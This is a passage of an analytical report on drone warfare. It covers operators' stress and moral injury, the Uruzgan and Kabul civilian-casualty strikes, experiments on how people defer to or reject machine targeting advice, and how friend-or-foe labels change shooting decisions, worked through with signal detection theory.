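Long service and long hours predicted symptoms better than anything else the researchers measured. Operators who had spent more than two years at their station were 2.6 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who had spent less, and those who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely as those who worked less. Both estimates are imprecise, and together the two factors explained only a small part of the variation. More time at work also means more exposure to violence, so the study cannot separate the effects of exhaustion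 from the effects of what operators saw.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that 46 percent of Predator and Reaper pilots in an earlier Air Force survey described high operational stress, and that stress and exhaustion had more to do with long, erratic schedules than with combat. Among sensor operators, 48 percent of those on the Global Hawk reported high stress, compared with 41 percent of those on the Predator and Reaper. The Global Hawk carries no weapons, so killing can't be the main source of its operators' stress.

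Results from other forces vary. For *The contribution of personal and seniority variables*, Gal, Shelef and colleagues (2016) tested 41 Israeli drone operators, most of whom had watched battlefield scenes. The operators' average depression and anxiety scores were well below the cut-offs for diagnosis. A medical review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, cites a study of US Army operators in which 8.2 percent developed PTSD within 24 months. According to the review, drone operators' PTSD rates match or exceed those of some combat troops. These rates are hard to reconcile with the Air Force figures, although a count of new cases over two years and a survey of current symptoms measure different things.

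PTSD may also be the wrong condition to count, because counting it leaves out moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. A pilot can suffer moral injury without ever having been in danger. It isn't a psychiatric diagnosis, so Otto and Webber's search of medical records could not have found it. Much of the evidence comes from interviews, such as those Molenkamp and colleagues held with 11 people from the United States, the Netherlands and Israel. Interviews with so few people can show that drone crews experience moral injury, but not how common it is.

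None of these studies recorded what operators decided, so we cannot learn from them how often a crew declined to strike, mistook a civilian for a fighter or spoke up against an attack. Nor can we infer it from the operators' health, since an operator may feel guilty after a lawful strike or calm after a reckless one. Sleep is the closest link between the operators' health and their decisions. Even among operators who did not meet the criteria for PTSD, 32 percent reported at least moderate trouble sleeping, and Chappelle and colleagues note that poor sleep impairs attention and reasoning.

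### Uruzgan, February 2010

Before dawn on February 21, 2010, two SUVs and a pickup truck carrying about 30 civilians drove through central Afghanistan, near a village where US special forces and Afghan troops were operating. A Predator drone flying nearly three miles up followed them, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The soldiers were three and a half miles from the convoy. The drone's crew was in Nevada, and video analysts in Florida watched the same feed and sent the crew their observations by chat.

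The geographer Derek Gregory's *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, on Geographical Imaginations, reconstructs the night from the investigation file. An AC-130 gunship was also watching the convoy but was running out of fuel. The air controller, who directed air attacks for the ground force, radioed that they needed positive identification "to start dropping". He was treating identification as a step to complete before an attack, though it is supposed to be a test that a target can fail. The gunship left at 5:34. Its commander later said he had known the soldiers would be in greater danger without it.

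At about 6:15 the convoy stopped and the travellers knelt to pray. According to a Los Angeles Times account quoted by Mother Jones, the camera operator then said, "This is definitely it, this is their force," and added that praying was "what they do". The intelligence coordinator predicted that the men would do "something nefarious".

Afghan villagers and Taliban fighters both pray at dawn, so the prayer should have left the crew about as uncertain as before, but they took it as confirmation. Gregory describes the situation as gaining "interpretive momentum", with each ominous remark making the next one easier to believe.

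US helicopters then attacked the convoy with missiles and rockets. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, blamed both the drone crew and the command posts.

Physical distance explains less of this than one might expect. The drone crew in Nevada did not fire. The helicopter crews at the scene did, and the ground commander was only a few miles away. Distance mattered mainly because the commander could not see the vehicles himself and depended on what the drone crew told him. Being closer did help the helicopter crews recognize civilians, but only after they had begun killing them. The Press Herald reported that they stopped after their first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present.

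The unit in Florida took the unusual step of doubling the number of analysts, but this could not improve the poor image or widen the narrow view they all shared. Still, the video contained warnings, and Stars and Stripes reported that observers had seen two children before the strike.

The crew's expectations contributed more to the mistake than the camera did. McHale wrote that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was anything other than an attacking force, and called its reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional". The ground commander therefore received a description that left out much of the doubt.

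The chain of command should have restored doubt about whether the vehicles were a threat, but McHale found that poorly functioning command posts failed to give the ground commander the evidence and analysis showing that they were not. Commanders then took nearly 12 hours to report the civilian casualties. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, punished six US officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

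### Kabul, August 2021

On August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans, US forces followed a white Toyota Corolla through the city. They believed it carried Islamic State fighters and explosives. The driver, Zemerai Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. A US drone strike killed him, two other men and seven children, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021).

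Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and interviewed 29 people. He found no crime, but he did find "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). His full report is classified, so outsiders can't separate the causes as precisely as they can in the Uruzgan case.

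Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. According to The Intercept (2021), the errors built up over the eight hours Ahmadi was under surveillance. To people who already thought he was a bomber, any stop or passenger could look like part of the plot. Watching him for longer would have helped only if someone had considered what an aid worker's day would look like from above.

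The Washington Times (2021) reported that a child was visible on the video minutes before the strike, and Said counted the failure to notice the child among the errors. The child may have been hard to spot for someone looking for a bomb.

Said's finding about communication puts part of the fault on the organization. He did not publish enough for us to tell who knew what, or whether any one person had the information to stop the strike.

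Distance meant that nobody on the American side could walk up to the car and look inside. But Said's public findings do not suggest that the operators were indifferent to killing. He called the strike "an honest mistake" by operators who believed they were attacking Islamic State fighters, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported. The operators believed the troops and evacuees at the airport were at risk. Concern for them could make killing seem like the caring choice, as could concern for the five people shouting on the virtual railway tracks.

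Said warned against generalising about drone strikes from what he called a "very unique" case, with little time and a high threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* replied that his own account raised questions about the methods behind the whole programme. The Uruzgan strike supports that reply, since Americans had made a similar mistake there 11 years earlier in different circumstances. But investigators studied both strikes because they went wrong, so the two cases can show how such errors happen but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

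Said also found no violation of the law of war. Using Uruzgan as a case study, Holder (2022) criticizes the assumption that civilian deaths are acceptable whenever an attack complied with the law. Legal compliance is a poor measure of how good an approval was if people can comply while sincerely believing something false.

### Pilots in goggles

First-person-view drones are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera, usually seen through goggles. Many carry explosives and fly into the target, so the pilot watches the target grow larger until the picture cuts out. Some models can finish the attack alone if they lose the link, but the pilot normally steers until impact.

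For a study by the organization Veteran Hub (2026), Skorokhod and colleagues interviewed 39 Ukrainian drone veterans between March and May 2026, not all of whom flew with goggles. The researchers had expected work through a screen to weaken the sense of reality. Most veterans said it had not, and rejected the comparison with a computer game. One said he felt "inside it", and another said he seemed to have wings instead of legs.

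Goggles can increase this sense of presence but reduce awareness of the wider situation. A 25-year-old veteran said that a pilot in goggles can't watch the video from other drones or see colleagues pointing out where to fly, and may not know that the target has moved. He found a screen much more convenient.

Crews could also feel psychologically distant from events they knew were real. One veteran said he could cope only by treating what he saw as unreal, and called a hit "just another tick in a report". A former infantryman found killing with a drone easier than killing with small arms. Others described excitement that faded into routine, and one said that destroying the enemy had become boring. Most did not regard strikes as the hardest part of the job.

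Journalists have reported similarly mixed reactions. Kyiv Post describes a pilot called Rascal who flew so close to a Russian mortar crew that he saw the men's eyes in his goggles. His hits also counted towards a tally and a leaderboard ranking, so his own side's scoring made the work game-like as much as the screen did. Nine leading pilots interviewed for Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) said they slept well and saw their hits as necessary defence. Observatorio Global's *‘Drone operators are hunted. You feel it from your first day’* describes a pilot named Elisabeth who struggles with the burden of the work but has got used to it.

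These are volunteers describing their own wartime conduct, and the nine pilots were at a competition for the best. Unlike a Reaper crew, they are defending their own country, often from a few kilometres behind the front, and Russian forces hunt them. Danger or conviction, rather than the goggles, may explain what they describe.

### Whom the crews feel close to

Several Ukrainian veterans said radio contact with the infantry kept the war real for them. They heard screams and reports of the dead from their own side, but saw the people they attacked as silent images. For many, the hardest missions were those in which they watched Ukrainian soldiers in trouble and could not help. Some reconnaissance operators wanted to retrain on attack drones for that reason.

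An interface can make operators feel closer to some of the people involved than to others, and feeling close to the troops they are protecting can increase their wish to strike. This may have happened in Uruzgan, where the aircrews were talking to soldiers they wanted to protect and had no contact with the families in the convoy.

One veteran recalled that his unit held fire on a building because civilians were sheltering in the basement. His sense of presence may have had little to do with that decision, because commanders had forbidden strikes with civilians in the target area and units usually made these decisions collectively. In other cases, units attacked even though civilians were present, and one participant justified this by citing the brigade's duty to protect its infantry.

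The record contains much stronger evidence that a sense of presence burdens some crews than that it makes them careful. One veteran thought of Ukrainian soldiers whenever he saw a dead Russian and found every strike mission hard, but he still carried them out.

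## Why do people accept a machine's advice on whom to strike?

People seem to accept a machine's advice mainly because they think it may be better than their own judgment, and because checking it takes time and effort. In experiments, they defer to it most often when they have nothing to check it against. The few experiments on soldiers and officer cadets have found less deference than many critics of targeting software expect. Some people also reject good advice, which can kill civilians too.

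### Acting on a wrong flag and missing an absent one

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice. For example, software marks a farmer's truck as a rocket launcher, and the officer approves the strike even though the video shows hay bales in the back. An omission error is failing to act because the machine gave no prompt. If the software doesn't detect a family under the trees, an officer who relies on it may never look there.

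An article in War on the Rocks (2026) describes a problem distinct from omission errors: software that sorts and filters information can keep some options from reaching the commander at all. In ordinary automation bias, by contrast, the commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. Being more sceptical of the recommendation would not help much if the software had already filtered out the better option.

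In 2003, errors in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, made more likely by an organization that relied on the automated settings by default.

People sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct advice. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to favour one's own judgment over a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine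 is more reliable.

Calibrated reliance means following a machine when it is likely to be right and overruling it when it is likely to be wrong. A person who distrusts everything the software produces has no automation bias, but is no better at telling a correct flag from a mistaken one.

### Why people stop checking

The simplest explanation is that thinking takes effort and people avoid it when they can. A machine's answer lets them skip the search for evidence, which is often sensible. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* notes that, ideally, leaving technical details to software frees people to consider larger questions, such as whether an attack is lawful. It becomes a problem when they also leave to the software the part they were supposed to check.

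Good software can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An officer who has checked 200 recommendations without finding a mistake has learned that checking is a waste of time, and may no longer be doing it when the 201st is wrong.

A heavy workload adds to the temptation to accept a machine's advice. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates the change in scale by comparing a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year with an AI system that produces 50 a day. Unless the number of reviewers grows as fast as the number of targets, each target gets less attention.

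Time pressure probably has a similar effect, although the evidence from targeting experiments is thin. Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in harder rounds of an aircraft identification task. Those rounds varied both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see, so we can't tell how much of this small effect came from time pressure.

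People may also accept a machine's advice because it spreads responsibility, even if they don't believe the machine is right. If the judgment turns out to be bad, a person who followed the software can share the blame with it and with the commanders who approved its use, instead of bearing the guilt alone. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this moral buffering in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* and warn that it can lead people to protect themselves at the expense of sound judgment. The idea is plausible, but laboratory experiments are poorly suited to testing it because nobody faces an inquiry after a simulated strike.

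Organizations can also lead unbiased operators to defer too much to a machine. If a unit's procedures require operators to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, those who defer to it are following orders. Kahn and colleagues attribute such errors to senior officers' decisions, and the War on the Rocks article similarly blames institutions that reward speed and treat deliberation as an obstacle.

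### Advice from a robot that was guessing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people deferred to a robot whose advice was random. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone on flights to 12 destinations. At each destination, the participant saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four pictures carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde, which meant civilians. One of the eight then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

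The participant answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then the robot gave its opinion. It agreed in half of the trials and disagreed in the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant then answered and rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Nobody told participants during the task whether they had been right.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. They also explained that letting enemies go would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect the innocent just by never firing. The robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs.

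The first experiment had 135 undergraduates, and the second had 423 American adults recruited online. None of them took part as soldiers.

| Result | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision on whether to kill when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
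| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

UC Merced's own account, *Study* (2024), rounds this to a fall in accuracy from about 70 to about 50 percent. The fall applies only to the half of the trials in which the robot disagreed. In the other half, people nearly always kept their first answer, so accuracy over all 12 trials must have fallen by roughly half as much.

Bad advice did so much damage here because there were only two possible answers, so anyone who was right and switched to the robot's answer ended up wrong. A person whose first answer was right 72 percent of the time, and who always switched when the robot disagreed, would have ended up right in only 28 percent of the disputed trials. The students did better than this partly because they switched more readily when their first answer was wrong.

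When the robot agreed, people who kept their answer became about 16 points more confident, even though its opinion was random and gave them no new information. An officer who glances at a truck, thinks it is a launcher and then sees the software's matching label may feel that two independent judgments support the same conclusion. That feeling is justified only if the software is reliable and the officer formed a judgment before seeing the label.

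The robot's appearance and physical presence made little difference to how often people changed their answers. Some of the students sat with a life-sized humanoid robot that moved and gestured, and others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The researchers found no difference between the two groups. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a virtual humanoid, 68.9 percent with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1 percent with the same machine when it gave its opinions in a text box.

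What people thought of the robot's ability mattered more. Those who rated it as more intelligent gave way more often, and the online participants on average rated it as better at the task than themselves. Given that belief, giving way was fairly reasonable, since their confidence in their first answers averaged only about 56 out of 100 and they couldn't look at the marked picture again. Their mistake was to assume the robot was competent without any evidence that it was. Holbrook and colleagues reply that people might have grown suspicious of a robot that called itself fallible and disagreed with them half the time. But without feedback, participants couldn't tell whether they or the robot had been wrong.

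People changed their minds on the robot's advice less often when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. It was therefore easier for the robot to persuade them not to kill than to kill, which is somewhat reassuring.

The researchers say their task does not resemble real military methods of detecting threats, and they recommend testing people with relevant expertise. Their experiments also had no human adviser for comparison, so we can't tell whether people defer to machines in particular or to anyone who seems knowledgeable.

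People sometimes defer to a machine even when they can check its advice. *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes earlier staged emergencies in which people tended to follow a robot away from clearly marked exits and towards obvious danger, even after it had made visible errors.

### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn did include human advisers. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants compared an aircraft's features with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

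After most answers, an adviser gave a suggestion that was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answers. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. In the other rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. That includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so they may have switched about twice as often when it disagreed, which is still below the rates Holbrook and colleagues found. When the adviser was well tested, people switched most often for a human, but when it was still in testing, they switched more often for an algorithm. People evidently defer to humans as well as machines, though they may be more forgiving of an unfinished machine than of a half-trained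 person.

The main finding is that people with some background in AI were more likely to change their answer on an algorithm's advice than people with the least or the most. Horowitz and Kahn combined participants' knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people who know it well have learned where it fails.

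The curve is less conclusive than this explanation suggests. Switching isn't the same as automation bias, because someone who switches may be correcting a mistake. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about AI correctly. The researchers also could not assign knowledge at random, so something else about the experts may explain their behaviour. However, some separate evidence suggests that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background were better at accepting corrections and rejecting bad advice.

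Confidence in one's own ability also mattered. People who got every practice round right later changed their decisions on an algorithm's advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This difference is desirable if confidence reflects skill, but a crew over Uruzgan was confident and wrong without any algorithm.

### Cadets and serving soldiers

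Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants in the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. For this comparison they used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to verify the answer.

The cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9 percent of trials, and the civilians in 9 percent. In a separate analysis of only the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 and 18 percent. Cadets switched more often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 percent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 percent), while the matched civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases.

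Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 percent of practice answers right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, although adjusting for this did not remove the difference. The cadets also knew more about AI and took the survey three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

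The researchers also reported that both groups rejected the algorithm's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably too high. They say they counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 1,592 civilian trials. If 702 people each did five easier rounds and an algorithm advised in four rounds out of nine, it would have advised in only about 1,560 trials altogether. The count therefore seems to include many trials in which the algorithm agreed with the participant's correct first answer and the participant kept it.

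Australian officer cadets showed no measurable response to a different kind of machine advice, labels like those that object-recognition software produces. Dobos and colleagues had 81 cadets act as gunners at a remote weapon, protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared, carrying a weapon or something harmless such as a camera or phone. They were ordered to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The labels were correct in some clips, incorrect in others and absent from the rest.

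The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision, though other features of the clips did. In one set of clips, for instance, cadets were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. A correct label might have prevented such mistakes, but the cadets apparently relied on their own judgment. The researchers had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Experiments on friend-or-foe aids in combat identification, covered in the next section, have found effects in both directions.

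The largest experiments on military personnel are Israeli. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real targeting decision support system and tested it in two experiments. A total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel took part, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially when they expected high collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap. Shereshevsky writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, and cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

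This result matters because most of the legal and ethical writing on such systems assumes the opposite. But being less willing to approve a machine's target doesn't show that people are good at noticing when the target is wrong. An officer could approve fewer of the machine's recommendations than of a colleague's without checking either. More detail raised approval, which isn't clearly good. Detail helps if it lets people judge the evidence, but it could also make a bad recommendation more convincing.

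The experiments differ in what people could see. The Australian cadets watched the stranger on video, and the West Point cadets had an aircraft and a guide to compare it with. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. An officer looking at clear footage of a launcher may be more like the cadets. But when software has picked out a man because of a pattern in his movements, the officer who has to approve the attack may be more like Holbrook's participants, since the screen may not show whether the software is right. The reassuring results may therefore not apply to systems that recommend people for attack from data that no reviewer has time to read.

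### A hypothetical example: 40 fighters among 1,000 people

The harm from deferring to the software depends on how often it is wrong, which can be surprisingly often. In an invented example, a town of 1,000 people has 40 fighters, and the software flags 90 percent of the fighters and 5 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 36 fighters and 48 people who are not fighters.

The software flags 36 of the 40 fighters, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the 960 other people, which is 48 people. Of the 84 people it flags, 36, or 43 percent, are fighters. A commander who hears that the software catches 90 percent of fighters might mistakenly suppose that 90 percent of the people it flags are fighters.

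A human reviewer now checks every flag and, we assume for the moment, never rejects a correct one. If the reviewer spots 80 percent of the 48 wrong flags and acts on all of them, about 38 come off the list. If the reviewer spots the same 38 but defers to the software two times in three, roughly as Holbrook's online participants did, only about 13 come off.

| Review | Fighters left on the list | Others left on the list | Share of flags that are right |
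|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 48 | 43% |
| Spots 80% of wrong flags and acts on it | 36 | about 10 | 79% |
| Spots 80% but gives way two times in three | 36 | about 35 | 51% |

A human has reviewed each list, and the two reviewers are equally good at recognizing a mistake. The lists differ by about 25 non-fighters whom the second reviewer had correctly doubted.

The assumption that the reviewer never rejects a correct flag is optimistic. If the first reviewer also rejected a quarter of the correct flags, 27 fighters would remain on the list and 74 percent of its flags would be right, only slightly fewer than before. But nine more fighters would escape attack and might go on to kill people. A commander who worries about this has a reason to press reviewers to trust the software, which could lead them to accept wrong flags again.

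The assumption that a reviewer would spot 80 percent of the mistakes may also be optimistic, because a reviewer working from the same data as the software may make the same errors, as people watching the same drone video can. Reviewing the list also cannot reveal the four fighters the software missed, because they are among the 916 people it did not flag.

The result also depends heavily on where commanders use the software. If 400 of the 1,000 people were fighters, the same software would flag 360 fighters and 30 others, so 92 percent of its flags would be right before anyone reviewed them. Reviewers who learned to trust the software at a front line full of soldiers would be relying on that experience in a town where more than half of its flags are wrong.

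## How does a friend-or-foe label change the decision to shoot?

A friend-or-foe label usually makes a shooter more accurate overall, but a wrong or missing label can leave a friend or a civilian in as much danger as if the shooter had no labelling system, or in more. Experiments on infantry aids show the benefit more clearly than the harm, which is easier to see in the record of air defence. American crews equipped with identification systems shot down an airliner in 1988 and two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing 293 people in total.

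### A coded reply or silence

Friendly fire killed 35 Americans and wounded 72 in the 1991 Gulf War, and armies then began looking for better ways to recognize their own side on the ground. Nobody knows how common friendly fire had been before, and estimates differ widely. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) puts it at about 2 percent of casualties in the two world wars. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) cites estimates of 10 to 15 percent for the same wars.

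In 1991, the quick fixes were orange panels and infrared beacons on vehicles. Dust and smoke hid the panels, and an enemy with the right equipment could see some of the beacons. Engineers therefore adapted a method that aircraft already used, in which the shooter's equipment sends a coded signal and the target's equipment sends a reply.

The US Army's Battlefield Combat Identification System labelled vehicles as friendly or unknown. When a gunner used a laser to measure the range to a vehicle, the system sent an encrypted query towards it. A friendly vehicle with a working transponder sent back an encrypted reply, and a light came on in the gunner's sight. If no valid reply arrived, the gunner heard a voice message that the target was unknown. The exchange took less than a second. A version for infantry put the device that sent the query on the rifle and the transponder on the helmet.

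A reply is strong evidence that the target is a friend, because an enemy would have to fake or steal the code, but silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy. A silent target may be a civilian, an ally whose army uses different equipment, or a friend with a flat battery, a broken antenna or a wall blocking the signal. This is why the system reports "unknown" when it gets no reply and leaves the shooter to decide.

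How much a shooter can learn from a missing transponder reply depends on who else is in the area. Suppose ten enemies and ten friends are fighting in an empty valley, and nine of the friends have working transponders. Eleven people will not reply, and ten of them are enemies. If the same fight takes place in a village with 90 civilians, 101 people will not reply, and still only ten are enemies. The equipment works equally well in both places, but the chance that a person who does not reply is an enemy falls from 91 percent in the valley to 10 percent in the village.

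### Labels that can assert "enemy"

Aided target recognition software detects possible targets in a sensor image and classifies them without the target's cooperation. An image classifier compares the image with patterns from its training examples and outputs the class that fits best, often with a score. If its classes include enemy vehicles, it can mark a vehicle as an enemy, which an interrogator cannot do. It might also identify an ambulance, which carries no military transponder.

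However, the classifier relies on appearance, which does not always show whose side something is on. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so software that recognized a T-72 perfectly would still have no basis for calling it hostile unless somebody had decided in advance that every T-72 in the area belonged to the enemy.

An interrogator therefore mostly fails by leaving a friend unidentified, which should leave the shooter as uncertain as before, whereas a classifier can label a friend or a civilian "enemy". This difference matters less if shooters tend to treat "unknown" as "enemy", and some of the experiments below suggest that they partly do.

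### Sensitivity and criterion

A friend-or-foe label might change how well a person tells enemies from friends, how much evidence the person demands before shooting, or both. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s, partly for spotting aircraft on radar.

The theory treats a shooter's impression of each figure as a single number, x, which is higher the more the figure resembles an enemy. Enemies get higher numbers on average, but impressions vary, so some friends look more hostile than some enemies. In the simplest version, the impressions of friends and of enemies each follow a bell curve of the same width. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the shooter can't tell friends from enemies. The shooter fires when x is above the criterion, c, which is measured from halfway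 between the peaks.

With Φ standing for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point, the two rates are:

share of enemies fired on = Φ(d′/2 − c)

share of friends fired on = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

A shooter with a sensitivity of 1.5 and a neutral criterion of zero would fire on 77 percent of enemies and 23 percent of friends. If a label on the display lowered the criterion by 0.5 but carried no information, perhaps because the software puts it on everyone, the shooter would fire on 89 percent of enemies and 40 percent of friends.

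Sensitivity is still 1.5, so the shooter is more willing to fire but no better at telling enemies from friends. Out of 100 enemies and 100 friends, the shooter hits 12 more enemies and 17 more friends, so a commander who counted only the enemies would conclude that the label worked.

Researchers count how often people fired on enemies and on friends, then convert the two rates into distances along the bell curve. They calculate sensitivity from the difference between these distances, and the criterion from their average.

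### Where the criterion should be

A low criterion isn't always a mistake. The best one depends on how many enemies there are and how bad each kind of error is:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(friends ÷ enemies) × (cost of shooting a friend ÷ cost of sparing an enemy)]

Before looking, the shooter knows the odds that a figure is an enemy. An impression of x multiplies those odds by e raised to the power d′x. Shooting is the better choice when the resulting odds, multiplied by the harm of sparing an enemy, exceed the harm of shooting a friend. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the formula.

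For a shooter with a sensitivity of 1.5, the best criterion is zero if friends and enemies are equally common and both errors are equally bad. If shooting a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best criterion rises to about 0.9, and the shooter fires on 5 percent of friends but only 43 percent of enemies. If the errors are equally bad but there are nine enemies for every friend, it falls to about −1.5, and the shooter fires on 99 percent of enemies and 76 percent of friends. This is rational by the formula because there are so few friends to hit, but those friends could reasonably object to such a high risk.

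The formula is a poor guide for decisions about civilians. It treats every death as a harm that enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh, whereas the law of war requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are unsure of that person's status.

### Who gains and who loses from a good label

An informative label should change the shooter's criterion because it changes the odds that the target is an enemy. For example, suppose software correctly labels 80 percent of enemies and 80 percent of friends, and its errors are independent of the shooter's. Suppose also that friends and enemies are equally common, and that shooting a friend is as bad as failing to shoot an enemy. A target labeled "enemy" is then four times as likely to be an enemy as a friend, so a shooter with a sensitivity of 1.5 should lower the criterion by about 0.9. After a "friend" label, the shooter should raise it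 by the same amount.

| Situation | Enemies fired on | Friends fired on |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 77% | 23% |
| Correct label | 95% | 5% |
| Wrong label | 43% | 57% |
| All cases with a label | 85% | 15% |

The label cuts friendly fire by about a third and helps the shooter hit more enemies. But a friend whom the software mislabels is more than twice as likely to be fired on as a friend with no label. Out of 100 friends, the software labels 20 as enemies. The shooter fires on 15 of the 100, and about 11 of those 15 are among the mislabeled 20. This happens even though the shooter reasons correctly and has no automation bias, because sensible use of an imperfect label puts the people it mislabels at greater risk.

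In practice, the software's errors and the shooter's may not be independent. An enemy jacket on a friendly soldier could mislead both, and the shooter would then lower the criterion for shooting too far.

### Twelve soldiers with live ammunition

An early experiment suggested that people are not especially sensitive to how reliable an automated aid is. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), whose study Kogler describes, showed college students pictures of the terrain at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, some of which contained camouflaged soldiers. An aid gave its own answer on whether a soldier was there, and was right 60, 75 or 100 percent of the time. The students over-relied on it more often than they under-relied on it, even when it was right only 60 percent of the time. However, finding a soldier in a picture is a different task from deciding whether he is a friend or an enemy, and the students faced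 no bad consequences for mistakes. The researchers called for tests in more realistic and stressful conditions.

Kogler ran such a test in 2002 at a US Army firing range. Twelve military police soldiers fired live M16 rounds at silhouettes that popped up 75 to 200 metres away for three or four seconds. Each scenario had ten enemy silhouettes in a tiger-stripe pattern and five friendly ones in standard US camouflage. The soldiers wore tinted goggles that let through 75, 10 or 2 percent of the light; the 2 percent level approximates dusk. Soldiers who pressed a switch on the rifle heard either "friend-friend-friend" or "unknown" in a headset.

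Each soldier shot with no aid, with an aid that recognized all five friends, and with an aid that recognized only three of the five. Kogler called the last aid 60 percent reliable, and it never labeled an enemy as a friend. He told the soldiers before each scenario which aid they had.

| Light through the goggles | Friends fired on without the aid | With the 60% aid | With the 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
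| 75% | 20 of 60 | 9 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 10% | 22 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| 2% | 41 of 60 | 17 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

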